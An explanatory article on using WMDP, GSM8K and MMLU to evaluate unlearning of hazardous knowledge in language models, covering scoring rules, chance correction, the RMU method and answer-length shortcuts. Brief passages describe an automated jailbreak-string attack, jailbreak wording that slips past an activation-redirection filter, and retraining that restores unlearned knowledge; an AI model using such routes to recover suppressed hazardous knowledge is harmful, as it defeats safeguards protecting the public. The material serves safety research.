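# Verifiable-answer benchmarks such as WMDP and GSM8K as measures of hazardous knowledge and lost skill in language models

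## What are WMDP and GSM8K, and why use questions with checkable answers?

A verifiable-answer benchmark is a set of questions with fixed correct answers, so a program can mark a language model's replies without human judgement. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, consists of 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Researchers use it to estimate how much a model knows that would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. GSM8K consists of about 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems, each with one number as its answer. Researchers who try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model can use WMDP to test whether the knowledge is gone and GSM8K to test whether the model can still do ordinary work.

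Researchers can trivially remove a model's hazardous knowledge by scrambling the model until it produces gibberish, or preserve its skill by leaving it alone. Any claim to have done both therefore needs two scores, a hazardous-knowledge score that should fall and a skill score that should stay the same.

Researchers most often need such a pair for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. Pan and Wang (2026) explain in *ICCU* that models learn from enormous collections of web text, some of it harmful, and that training a new model from scratch without the harmful part is too expensive. Unlearning usually starts with a forget set, which holds material the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds material it should keep. To make a model forget an invented town, Marrowby, someone would put the town's histories and newspapers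 in the forget set and a general encyclopedia in the retain set. Further training then disrupts how the model processes the Marrowby texts while keeping its processing of the encyclopedia stable. Afterwards, one test covers Marrowby and another covers everything else.

### Building WMDP

In early 2024, governments and large AI companies already had tests for dangerous capabilities, but the tests were private and covered only a few specific routes to misuse. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to give everyone else a way to measure these capabilities. Publishing such a test is risky because good questions about making weapons, with the right answers marked, can themselves teach people how to make them.

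The academics and technical consultants who wrote the WMDP questions began with threat models, which describe the stages of an attack and the knowledge each stage requires. In chemistry, the stages run from obtaining materials to making, purifying, transporting and using a compound. In cybersecurity, they run from scouting a target to finding a flaw, exploiting it and keeping control of the machine. The biology questions cover topics such as dual-use virology and viral vector research, which have ordinary medical uses.

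Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard and draw WMDP's questions from the middle level, yellow. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, and red is knowledge that would directly help an attacker. Yellow includes background to the red knowledge, parts of it, and related facts.

A company that guards a soft drink recipe is a harmless parallel. The recipe itself is red, knowledge of which flavour oils mix with syrup and how bottlers keep them from separating is yellow, and school chemistry is green. A tester who wants to know whether a stranger could reproduce the drink can ask the yellow questions in public without revealing the recipe. The method assumes that a model that gains or loses yellow knowledge also gains or loses red knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this once, using a private set of especially hazardous biology questions. Unlearning that lowered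 the public score also lowered the private one, and they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy. The result is encouraging, but Li and colleagues were testing their own benchmark, and they used only one private set, in biology.

The team screened the draft questions for sensitive content before publishing them. It immediately dropped any question that domain experts flagged. Biology and chemistry raised the most concern, so two more experts reviewed every question in those fields. Outside lawyers also helped the team check the questions against US export-control rules, which restrict the release of some technical information as well as goods.

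One objection to the whole design is that attackers may be held back mainly by a lack of equipment and materials, in which case a test of knowledge measures something that hardly matters. Li and colleagues give three answers for biology: laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease these material constraints in future, some knowledge helps a person get round them, and knowledge of a worse threat raises the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain. These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but they don't establish how much a given amount of it adds to the risk, and no multiple-choice score can.

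Papers give two different sizes for WMDP. The current set is smaller than the first release of March 2024, which had 4,157 questions according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*.

| Field | First release | Current set | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 | 247 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 | 238 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 | 4 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 | 489 |

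The maintainers gave their reasons in the project's README file, a copy of which is on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. On 23 April 2024, after comments from people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, they removed cybersecurity questions that were too long to process conveniently and biology questions with too little potential for misuse. They also fixed faulty formatting. The biology cut removed about one question in six because of their content, so biology scores from the benchmark's first weeks come from a somewhat different test than today's scores. Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* page, where most researchers would download the questions, has offered the smaller set since that April.

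Cybersecurity makes up 54% of the current questions and chemistry only 11%, so a pooled score would mostly reflect cybersecurity. Li and colleagues report scores for the three fields separately. They use the chemistry questions to test models but did not try to make models unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Unlearning does not use the benchmark questions. The biology forget set does include the scientific papers that the question writers drew on, so the test fairly closely matches the material the model is trained to forget. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the benchmark uses Wikipedia text for the retain set.

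### GSM8K and MMLU

OpenAI created GSM8K for a different purpose. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that models that did well on many other tasks made mistakes on math problems that took several steps. The team wanted problems hard enough to expose this weakness but easy enough for a bright middle-school student to solve every one.

Freelance contractors wrote the first thousand GSM8K problems, and the data-labelling company Surge AI then scaled up the work. Writers could borrow from draft questions generated by OpenAI's GPT-3, but the team told them not to reuse settings or templates and computed similarity scores between problems to help them avoid repetition. Workers then re-solved every problem, but never one they had written, and the team repaired or discarded any with conflicting answers. In a second round on a smaller sample,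 answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. Cobbe and colleagues take that as the share with serious errors or ambiguities, so even a perfect solver should expect to score a point or two below 100%. The dataset has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems.

Each GSM8K problem takes between two and eight steps. Here is an invented example. A school library has 6 shelves with 24 books on each. Pupils borrow a quarter of the books during the week and return 15 of them by Friday. How many books are on the shelves on Friday? The library starts with 6 × 24 = 144 books. Pupils borrow 144 ÷ 4 = 36, and 36 − 15 = 21 are still out on Friday, so 144 − 21 = 123 are on the shelves.

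No step in a GSM8K problem is hard, but each one depends on the steps before it, so a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. Models score much higher when they write the steps down. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to give the answer directly, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. GSM8K therefore tests whether a model can complete a series of simple steps correctly, and it requires almost no specialist knowledge.

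Researchers measure knowledge with MMLU, a four-option test in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect the test's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, many of them practice papers for university and professional exams. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that subject experts would score about 90%. Each subject has at least 100 test questions, so a researcher who has removed hazardous biology knowledge from a model can check its college biology score as well as its average across all subjects.

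### How a program marks the answers

On WMDP and MMLU, the program gives the model a question, its four options and the word "Answer:". It then compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable letter as the reply. One of the four letters is always chosen, so the model cannot decline, even if it would have refused in conversation.

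Other scoring rules can give very different results from the same questions. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, part of a library of model tests that the UK government maintains, has the model write its answer as a letter in a fixed format. It counts the share of correct answers and gives no credit for refusals. A model that knows most of the answers but refuses to give them could score near zero by written letters and 80% by letter probabilities.

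Pan and Wang count refusals directly. With their method, the open model Qwen3-14B refused 96% of WMDP's biology questions and about 3% of MMLU's. Those are good results for a filter, but the method gives the model written rules about what to refuse and leaves its parameters unchanged, so the knowledge is still there. A reader who sees "WMDP" in a table of results therefore has to check how the results were scored.

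GSM8K has no answer options, so the model writes out its working and a program compares the final number with the correct one. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* requires the reply to end with the answer on a line of its own and counts only an exact match. XTuner, an open-source toolkit for training models, offers a strict setting, which accepts a number only after a particular marker, and a flexible setting, which takes the last number in the reply. Both can mark a correct answer wrong. If a model solves the library problem and ends with "123 books are left after 5 days", the strict setting finds no marker and the flexible one reads the answer as 5. A fall in a GSM8K score may therefore mean that a model has lost some arithmetic skill, or only that it follows the required format less reliably, and someone has to read a few of the replies to tell which.

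The program can also mark a flawed solution as correct, because it ignores the working. A reply in which two mistakes cancel out gets full marks, and Cobbe and colleagues found solutions that reached the right number by faulty reasoning.

### Chance level and the above-chance share

WMDP and MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on MMLU, the three smaller ones scored near this level, between 24.9% and 26.0%, while the largest scored 43.9%. Random guessing on GSM8K scores close to zero because the questions don't list possible answers.

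This changes how to read a score. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the others. It earns 100*k* points from what it knows and 25(1 − *k*) from its guesses, which adds up to 25 + 75*k*. Solving for *k* gives the above-chance share:

above-chance share = (score − 25) / 75

Li and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 44.0% on the cybersecurity questions before any unlearning. Its above-chance share is 19/75, or about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82.2% in biology and 55.3% in cybersecurity, which correspond to above-chance shares of 76% and 40%.

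The formula is accurate only if a model guesses blindly when it does not know an answer, and models often do better than that. A model that knows no answer outright but can always rule out two of the four options will score 50%. Its above-chance share will be one third, all of it from partial knowledge. Shortcuts can also raise the score. If the right option tends to be the longest, a model can beat chance without knowing any biology.

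The 25% baseline for blind guessing also depends on the correct answers being spread evenly across the four letters. If too many of them were B, a model that always chose B would score above 25%. In March 2024, within days of WMDP's release, the maintainers corrected a fault in how the cybersecurity options were shuffled.

Luck also affects scores, most of all in chemistry, which has the fewest questions. Random guessing on the 408 chemistry questions will score within about four points of 25% 19 times out of 20. On the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, the margin is about two points. A model that knows nothing could therefore plausibly score 28% in chemistry, but is unlikely to do so in cybersecurity.

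### What checkable answers buy, and what they give up

Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is hard to grade and has no standard measure. The case for multiple choice is even stronger in unlearning, which requires repeated testing. Li and colleagues compared four unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B and tried many settings. Each setting produces a new version of the model, which has to be tested again. The biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP and the MMLU test questions together contain more than 17,000 items. A person who spent one minute grading each item would need about 290 hours per version, but a program can grade them unattended.

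Fixed answers also let laboratories compare results, provided they all prompt the model in the same way. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score, so Li and colleagues ran their tests through shared software that standardises the prompts. Epoch AI notes in *GSM8K* that exact-match scoring makes mistakes easy to compare across models and prompting strategies. On WMDP the model only has to produce a letter, so nobody has to generate, store or read hazardous instructions to find out whether the model could write them.

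An answer that is just a letter or a number shows very little of what a model can do. For example, if a baker's loaves keep coming out flat, a multiple-choice question can ask which of four faults is the cause, with the right answer already on the page. An open question makes the model think of possible causes itself, ask about the flour and the oven, and suggest what to try first. Some of WMDP's biology questions do touch on knowledge for troubleshooting experiments, but picking out a correct explanation is easier than producing one. Experts can test the harder skill by grading replies to open questions, but this is slow and expensive, experts disagree with one another, and in a hazardous field the replies may themselves be dangerous to keep.

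Red-team exercises, in which specialists spend hours or days trying to get harmful help from a model, resemble real misuse even more closely. They can follow a plan through many stages and show whether errors at one stage make the next one fail. Some also measure uplift, which is how much more successful a person is with a model's help. The organisers often cannot publish the details, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercises or use them to compare unlearning methods.

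Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits of WMDP. A model may have memorised a fact from a paper in its training data without understanding it. The biology questions are especially vulnerable to this because many came from freely available papers. Some dangers may appear only when a model works through a whole task. The questions also cannot show whether a model would provide its knowledge in a useful form when someone needed it. Their proposed policy use fits these limits. A model that scores above some threshold on WMDP would go on to a fuller evaluation, such as red-teaming by biosecurity experts. A quick test suits this screening because it can pick out, from dozens of versions of a model, the few worth a week of an expert's time.

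## How do researchers test whether unlearning has worked?

Researchers score a model on WMDP and on a general test such as MMLU, apply their unlearning method, and score the model again. Li and colleagues set this pattern in 2024 in the paper that introduced WMDP. Papers from 2026 still follow it, and several use the same small model, Zephyr-7B.

### One experiment from start to finish

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 63.7% of the biology questions, 44.0% of the cybersecurity questions and 58.1% of the MMLU questions correctly. Li and colleagues then gathered the text they wanted it to forget. For biology, they collected papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had another language model, Mixtral-8x7B, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail about attacks. They kept only passages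 that scored 9 or more.

The researchers had prepared general biology papers and ordinary programming material as the text the model should keep. They used Wikipedia articles instead, because the method worked better when that text had little in common with the text to be unlearned. Training the model to preserve its handling of closely related material risked restoring the knowledge it had just lost.

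The team tried short training runs of 150, 300 and 500 updates to the model's parameters, alternating between biology and cybersecurity. Afterwards, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% in biology, 28.2% in cybersecurity and 57.1% on MMLU.

Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of the unlearning training because they wanted methods that could remove a whole field of knowledge using only a limited sample of it. Suppose someone trains a model to forget the newspapers of Marrowby, the invented town, and the model then fails a quiz about Marrowby that was not in the training data. The loss extends beyond the particular sentences in the newspapers, which is some evidence that the model no longer knows the subject.

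Researchers can run the same experiment with harmless subjects. Li and colleagues released three practice versions, in which a model should lose the ability to answer MMLU questions on economics, law or physics but still answer the rest. The text used for unlearning comes from openly licensed textbooks. When they unlearned physics, scores in high-school and college physics fell sharply, while scores in mathematics changed little.

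### Why the two scores belong on one plot

Neither the WMDP score nor the MMLU score alone is enough to show that unlearning has worked, because a model that produces only noise also scores about 25% on WMDP, and Zephyr-7B scores 58% on MMLU before any unlearning.

Li and colleagues plotted scores on WMDP's biology questions against scores on MMLU, with one point for each setting they tried. The original Zephyr-7B scores 63.7 on biology and 58.1 on MMLU. Perfect unlearning would lower its biology score to 25, the score expected from guessing, and leave MMLU at 58.1. A model so damaged that it could only guess would score 25 on both. Along the straight line between the original model and the damaged one, a model loses the same share of its above-chance score on each test, so a method that lands on that line has damaged the model generally instead of selectively removing biology knowledge.

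The target score on WMDP is 25%, which is what random guessing would yield on its four-option questions. A model that scored 5% would have to recognise most of the right answers to avoid them.

### How CUT and RMU work

The first version of the paper, in March 2024, presented a method called CUT. The final version replaced it with a simpler one, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Both change activations, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. Later layers take these numbers as input, so badly wrong numbers in an early layer make everything after it wrong too.

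RMU starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and training changes the other. Write *h*(*t*) for the frozen copy's activations on token *t* at some chosen layer, and *h′*(*t*) for the changing copy's activations at the same place. Before training, the team draws a random direction *u*, a list of numbers with total length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout. A number *c* sets how far along that direction the activations should go. The forget loss measures how far they still are from that target:

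forget loss = average of ‖*h′*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² over the tokens of the forget text

The double bars stand for length, so the expression is a squared distance. The retain loss measures how far the activations on ordinary text have drifted from their old values:

retain loss = average of ‖*h′*(*t*) − *h*(*t*)‖² over the tokens of the retain text

Training then reduces a weighted sum of the two:

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

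Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, the target is (6, 8). A token in a Marrowby newspaper with activations (1, −2) then has a forget loss of 5² + 10² = 125, and training will push it towards the target. If this push also shifts a token in the encyclopedia from (2, 1) to (2.1, 0.9), the squared distance is only 0.02, but with *α* at 1,200, the value Li and colleagues chose for Zephyr-7B, it adds 24 to the total loss. Because even a small drift on ordinary text raises the loss this much, training tends to produce changes that move the Marrowby activations and almost nothing else.

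The team computed both losses at a single early layer, the seventh in Zephyr-7B, and changed parameters only in that layer and the two before it. During training of the larger model Yi-34B, activations on hazardous text grew enormously after about 200 updates, but activations on general biology papers and programming text stayed close to their original size, even though the retain loss used neither kind of text.

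CUT had the same two-part structure but a more meaningful direction. To make the model process hazardous text as a beginner would, the team took its activations when a prompt described it as a novice in the subject, subtracted its activations when a prompt described it as an expert, and steered towards the difference. When the team later varied the parts of the method, they found that the direction hardly mattered. CUT worked because it made the activations too large for later layers to handle, and a random direction with the same length worked just as well. The team could not have learned this from the benchmark scores, because a model that processes the text as a novice and a model whose later layers can't handle the activations both score near 25%.

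### The results of 2024

Scores from the two versions circulate side by side. The method changed between them, and so did the set of questions.

| Model and test | First version (CUT) | Final version (RMU) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 63.7 → 31.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | 44.0 → 28.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, biology | 76.3 → 30.9 | 75.3 → 30.7 |
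| Yi-34B, MMLU | 72.9 → 69.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

In the first version, Zephyr-7B's biology score started 40.5 points above chance and fell by 36.2 points, losing 89% of that margin. Its MMLU score started 33.5 points above chance and fell by 1.5 points, losing 4.5%. In the final version, the losses are 84% and 3%. The damage is highly selective in both versions, although scores on MMLU's virology and computer security subjects fell much more than the MMLU average.

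Li and colleagues ran three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B for comparison. LLMU trains the model in reverse on the forget text, making that text less probable. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on the forget text and agree with it on the retain text. SSD finds the parameters that matter more for the forget text than for the retain text and shrinks them. For each method, the table gives the share of the above-chance score it removed, calculated from the final version's results, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

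| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry (not a target) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 11% | 24% | 21% | 40% | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 51% | 25% | 26% | 21% | 1.43 |
| SSD | 35% | 47% | 58% | 53% | 5.48 |
| RMU | 84% | 83% | 0% | 3% | 7.10 |

LLMU removed a larger share of the model's general knowledge than of its hazardous biology. SSD did too, and it harmed chemistry, a subject it was not meant to remove, more than either of its targets. A paper that reported only a fall in WMDP scores could have presented both methods as partial successes.

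The chemistry column is a useful control because a method that removes only what it targets should not change that score. RMU left the score at 45.8% on Zephyr-7B but lowered it from 58.6% to 55.4% on Yi-34B.

The comparison probably makes RMU look somewhat better than it is. SCRUB and SSD began as methods for image classifiers, and Li and colleagues had to adapt them to text. They also note that SCRUB is known to do badly when most of the relevant training data is unavailable, as it was here.

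### A model that picks letters but cannot converse

MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to score multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B scored 7.33. After LLMU it scored 1.00, the lowest possible score, although it still answered 44.7% of the MMLU questions correctly (45.2% in the first version). After SCRUB, the model scored 51.2% on MMLU but only 1.43 on MT-Bench.

A model that can no longer produce readable text can still answer MMLU questions correctly, because MMLU is scored by letter probabilities and never requires the model to write a sentence. The right letter only has to be slightly more probable than the other three. GSM8K would be harder for such a model to pass because it requires written working.

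Unlearning can also leave a model fluent but with much less knowledge. SSD appears to have done this to Zephyr-7B, which scored lower on MMLU than it did after LLMU but had a conversation score of 5.48. Neither score can substitute for the other, so a claim that a method "preserves capabilities" depends a good deal on which one the researchers measured.

RMU cost Zephyr-7B 0.23 points in conversation and Yi-34B 0.06.

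### Looking inside the model

A low WMDP score might mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or only that it still has the knowledge but no longer uses it to answer. Li and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with linear probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. For each question, a probe computes a weighted sum of one layer's activations for each of the four option letters and picks the letter with the largest sum. The team trained probes at every layer of the unlearned models on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. If the activations still encoded the right answer in some simple way, the probes would find it even when the model's own reply was wrong.

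The probes scored only slightly above chance. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than hide the information superficially.

The researchers also tested Yi-34B with an automated attack, which searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply with a request. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps. It had produced only gibberish against the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. The trial used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

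The failure of linear probes to recover hazardous knowledge after RMU is weaker evidence of unlearning than it looks. A linear probe can detect only information that can be read from a weighted sum of activations. RMU also trains one layer's activations on all hazardous text towards the same target. To the extent that this succeeds, different questions produce similar activations at that layer, and no probe there could tell their answers apart. The probes' failure at that layer therefore mostly reflects what RMU is trained to do. RMU also leaves the parameters outside the three edited layers unchanged.

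When they announced the benchmark, Li and colleagues wrote that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". But because RMU changes only three layers, they allow in the paper that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and they found that further training could restore the cybersecurity score. The difference between removing knowledge and hiding it matters a great deal once anyone can download the parameters. It matters less in the setting they had in mind, where a company keeps the model on its own computers and outsiders see only its replies and perhaps the probabilities behind them.

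### Methods of 2026

Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral are old models now, and RMU has become the method that researchers try to beat with newer unlearning methods. One of these does not train the model. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, sort the forget text into clusters by topic and record the model's average activations for each cluster. A small separate program then compares each user's question with the clusters. If the question resembles one, the system subtracts that cluster's direction from the model's activations and rescales the result to the activations' original length. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged. This method changes the direction of the activations but keeps their length, whereas RMU makes them too long.

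On Zephyr-7B, the redirection lowered the cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, which is within the range expected from guessing. The MMLU score fell from 58.90% to 58.05%. Instructing the model in a prompt did not lower the cybersecurity score, which was 44.00%.

These scores are better than RMU's, but Turani and colleagues say that the knowledge stays in the parameters. Anyone who has the model's files or removes the stored directions gets the original model back. The low score is for the whole system a company would run, and WMDP questions suit that system because they state their topic openly. On another benchmark, which asks about invented authors, 86% of relevant questions triggered the redirection, but only 74% did with standard jailbreak wording.

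Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, combine a change to the parameters with a refusal. They use a quantity called energy, which they compute from the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token:

energy = −log(sum of e^score over all tokens)

High raw scores give low energy, which the researchers take as a sign that the model has a definite answer. Their training raises the energy on the forget text and keeps it low on the retain text. When the trained model's reply has energy above a threshold, the system replaces it with a refusal. Accuracy fell from 64.6% to 25.7% on biology, from 39.2% to 27.4% on cybersecurity, and from 58.5% to 52.6% on MMLU. The MMLU loss is about 18% of the above-chance score, much worse than the 3% that Li and colleagues reported for RMU two years earlier.

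Yang and colleagues also ran RMU themselves and got a very different result from the original result, so we can't conclude that the newer method is inferior.

| Who ran it | Method | Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | RMU | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Turani and colleagues | Activation redirection | 43.1 → 26.5 | 58.9 → 58.05 |
| Yang and colleagues | RMU | 39.2 → 28.8 | 58.5 → 49.4 |
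| Yang and colleagues | Energy method | 39.2 → 27.4 | 58.5 → 52.6 |

The same unlearning method, applied to the same model, lowered the MMLU score by one point in one laboratory and nine in another. Part of the reason may be that Yang and colleagues reduced the biology score to 25.6%, while Li and colleagues stopped at 31.2%, and removing those last few points can lower MMLU sharply. Yang's group also searched a different set of layers. Even the cybersecurity score of the original model, before unlearning, varies by almost five points between papers, so the testing must differ in some way too.

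This makes comparisons across papers less reliable. Turani and colleagues copied their RMU figures from Li and colleagues instead of rerunning the method. Their lead on MMLU is about half a point, but their starting score was 0.8 points higher than the one in the final RMU paper. Comparisons within a single paper are safer, but WMDP hardly ranks methods that all score close to chance. All seven methods tested by Yang and colleagues brought biology accuracy to between 25% and 28%, so the ranking depends mostly on MMLU. The energy method beat its nearest rival there by 1.1 points, with a spread of about 2.5 points between repeated runs.

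Tuning also makes test results less certain. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked unlearning runs on the invented-authors benchmark and found that the training loss fell steadily, while the balance between forgetting and retention improved and then worsened. Researchers therefore can't tell from the training loss when to stop. They have to produce and test many versions of the model, and settings that work for one model often fail on another. If they choose the best version using the same questions they use for the published score, some of its advantage will be luck.

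### When WMDP questions enter the training

Some newer unlearning methods need hazardous questions with known answers, which WMDP supplies. The method in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) first finds the components of a model that most increase its preference for the right option over the others on WMDP. To find them, it pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on a similar topic, swaps one component's activations between the two, and measures how far the preference for the right answer shifts. It then edits only those components and avoids changes that would affect ordinary abilities.

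On the open model Qwen3-8B, the average WMDP score across biology, cybersecurity and chemistry fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, while the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Plain reverse training reached a similar WMDP score but kept only 87.4%. Das and Roy also show that the model loses more general performance for each additional point of forgetting. When they allowed the method to edit 1% of the parameters, the WMDP score fell to 41.2% and the model kept 96.1% of its performance. Editing 5% lowered the WMDP score by another 2.4 points, but general performance dropped by a further 4.3 points.

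Both headline figures need converting to above-chance scores before they can be compared with the earlier ones. At 38.9%, the model keeps more than a third of its above-chance score, so it forgot much less than Zephyr-7B did under RMU. "Performance kept" also understates the loss, because it includes points that guessing would earn. A model that falls from 60% to 57.5% on a four-option test keeps 95.8% of its score but loses 7% of its above-chance score.

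Das and Roy used none of their test questions to locate or edit components. That rules out simple memorising of the test, but the training and test questions still came from the same benchmark, so they share authors, layout and phrasing. Li and colleagues instead trained on scientific papers and tested on quiz questions. Suppose a model learns from a hundred quiz questions about Marrowby to answer wrongly whenever it sees four options about the town. It will fail the next hundred too, but might still write an accurate essay about Marrowby. A low score after such training shows that the effect carries over to other WMDP questions, which is a weaker finding than a low score after training on papers. Asking about the held-out facts without giving answer options would help to show whether the model had lost the facts or only the ability to answer that kind of quiz.

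## What does a WMDP question test besides hazardous knowledge?

Li and colleagues checked whether WMDP can stand in for more dangerous knowledge by testing models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

The check is good evidence that unlearning aimed at WMDP's topics also reaches more dangerous questions, but much weaker evidence that a score on either set measures only knowledge. Both sets came from the same project and have the same format, so a flaw in one is probably in the other too. If right answers tend to be longer than wrong ones in both, a model that favours long answers will score higher on both, and the scores will agree even though part of each has nothing to do with biology. The withheld set also has only 122 questions, so a score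 near 65% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which could hide real differences between the sets.

A drop in WMDP accuracy after unlearning doesn't show whether the model had been answering from hazardous knowledge or from cues in the wording. CUT and RMU leave a model unable to process text that resembles the forget set, so it will miss such questions in either case.

### Picking the longest answer

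Such a cue is called a shortcut. Here is an invented example. Why did Marrowby's council move the market in 1911?

- A. To save money
- B. After a fire
- C. Because carts queuing for the stalls blocked the only bridge on market days
- D. To please the mayor

C is a good guess even for a reader who has never heard of Marrowby. Question writers can easily make the right answer more detailed than the wrong ones by accident, because a right answer often needs extra detail to be strictly true.

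WMDP's biology questions can sometimes be answered from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. It also found that three open models scored higher than that when given the four options without the question: Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Exposure to the benchmark during training is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, the highest of the three, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

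The evidence for cybersecurity is thinner. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, suspected that guessable questions explained some of the points an unlearned model regained after further training. They used another model, Claude Opus 4.1, to look for a pattern, and its output described the right answers as often the most detailed ones. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy had risen (52%) and in one of the other 7 (14%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven, and Sondej and Yang tested the pattern on the same questions that had suggested it.

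A reader can also guess some right answers from the wording of the question. A harmless equivalent would ask what the "max-loaves" setting on a bakery oven controls, and offer "the maximum number of loaves" as an option.

Shortcuts change the meaning of the above-chance share, which treats 25% as the score of someone who knows nothing. If a reader who knows nothing about the subject but is good at tests scores *f* instead, the formula becomes:

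share = (score − *f*) / (100 − *f*)

The table applies it to the biology scores that Li and colleagues reported, with the floor set first by blind guessing and then by the longest-option rule.

| Model | Biology score | Share if *f* = 25 | Share if *f* = 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 76% | 67% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 67% | 54% |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 52% | 33% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2% | 8% | below zero |

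The higher floor affects the weaker models most. Zephyr-7B's share falls from about half to a third, while GPT-4's falls by only nine points.

In the last row, Zephyr-7B after RMU scored about 15 points less than it would have by always picking the longest option. A model that had lost only its hazardous knowledge could still notice which option looked most carefully written, so it might score well above 25%. O'Brien and colleagues' own models, which never saw most of the hazardous text in training, scored about 40%. A score close to 25% may therefore mean that the model has also stopped using the options sensibly. If so, the usual target for unlearning is too low, and a method that reaches it has damaged more than the model's hazardous knowledge.

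How far 25% is below the right floor depends on the model. The 46% comes from deliberately applying a rule about answer length, and Zephyr-7B may never have relied on length. The right floor for a given model is probably between 25% and the low fifties, and the only way to find it is to test a similar model that lacks the knowledge.

### A set of questions without the giveaways

O'Brien and colleagues tried to repair the biology test by removing every question that all three of their models had answered correctly from the options alone. This removed 405 questions, or 32% of the total, and left a "robust" set of 868. If the models' correct answers had been unrelated to one another, all three would have been right on only about 180 questions. The actual number was more than twice that, so some questions must be much easier than others to answer from the options alone.

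The repair is incomplete, because a question stayed in the set if even one model missed it. The three models' overall scores imply that they still averaged about 30% on the remaining 868 questions when shown only the answer options. A fourth model might find cues that these three missed.

O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on unfiltered text. It scored 52.8% on the full biology test, 73.3% on the 405 questions removed as suspect and 43.2% on the robust questions that remained. After correcting for guessing, its score was 37% on the full test and 24% on the robust set, so removing the suspect questions cut its apparent knowledge by about a third.

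A model may also do badly on WMDP because it has seen few multiple-choice questions and handles the format poorly. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training material, after removing any that might teach the hazardous biology. Both the ordinary model and one trained on filtered text gained about two points on the robust set. The gap of almost ten points between them stayed the same, which is good evidence that it came from a difference in knowledge.

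Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows how easily biology scores can rise for the wrong reason. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers so that the facts were wrong, then trained some of their filtered models on the result. Scores often rose, even though the false text should not have taught the models correct biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to exploit cues in the questions. They did not test that explanation directly, and some true statements may have survived the rewriting.

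### When guessing takes knowledge

A model that answers without seeing the question may have used a shortcut, or it may have inferred the question from the options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might reason that the other three are hard to dispose of, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason.

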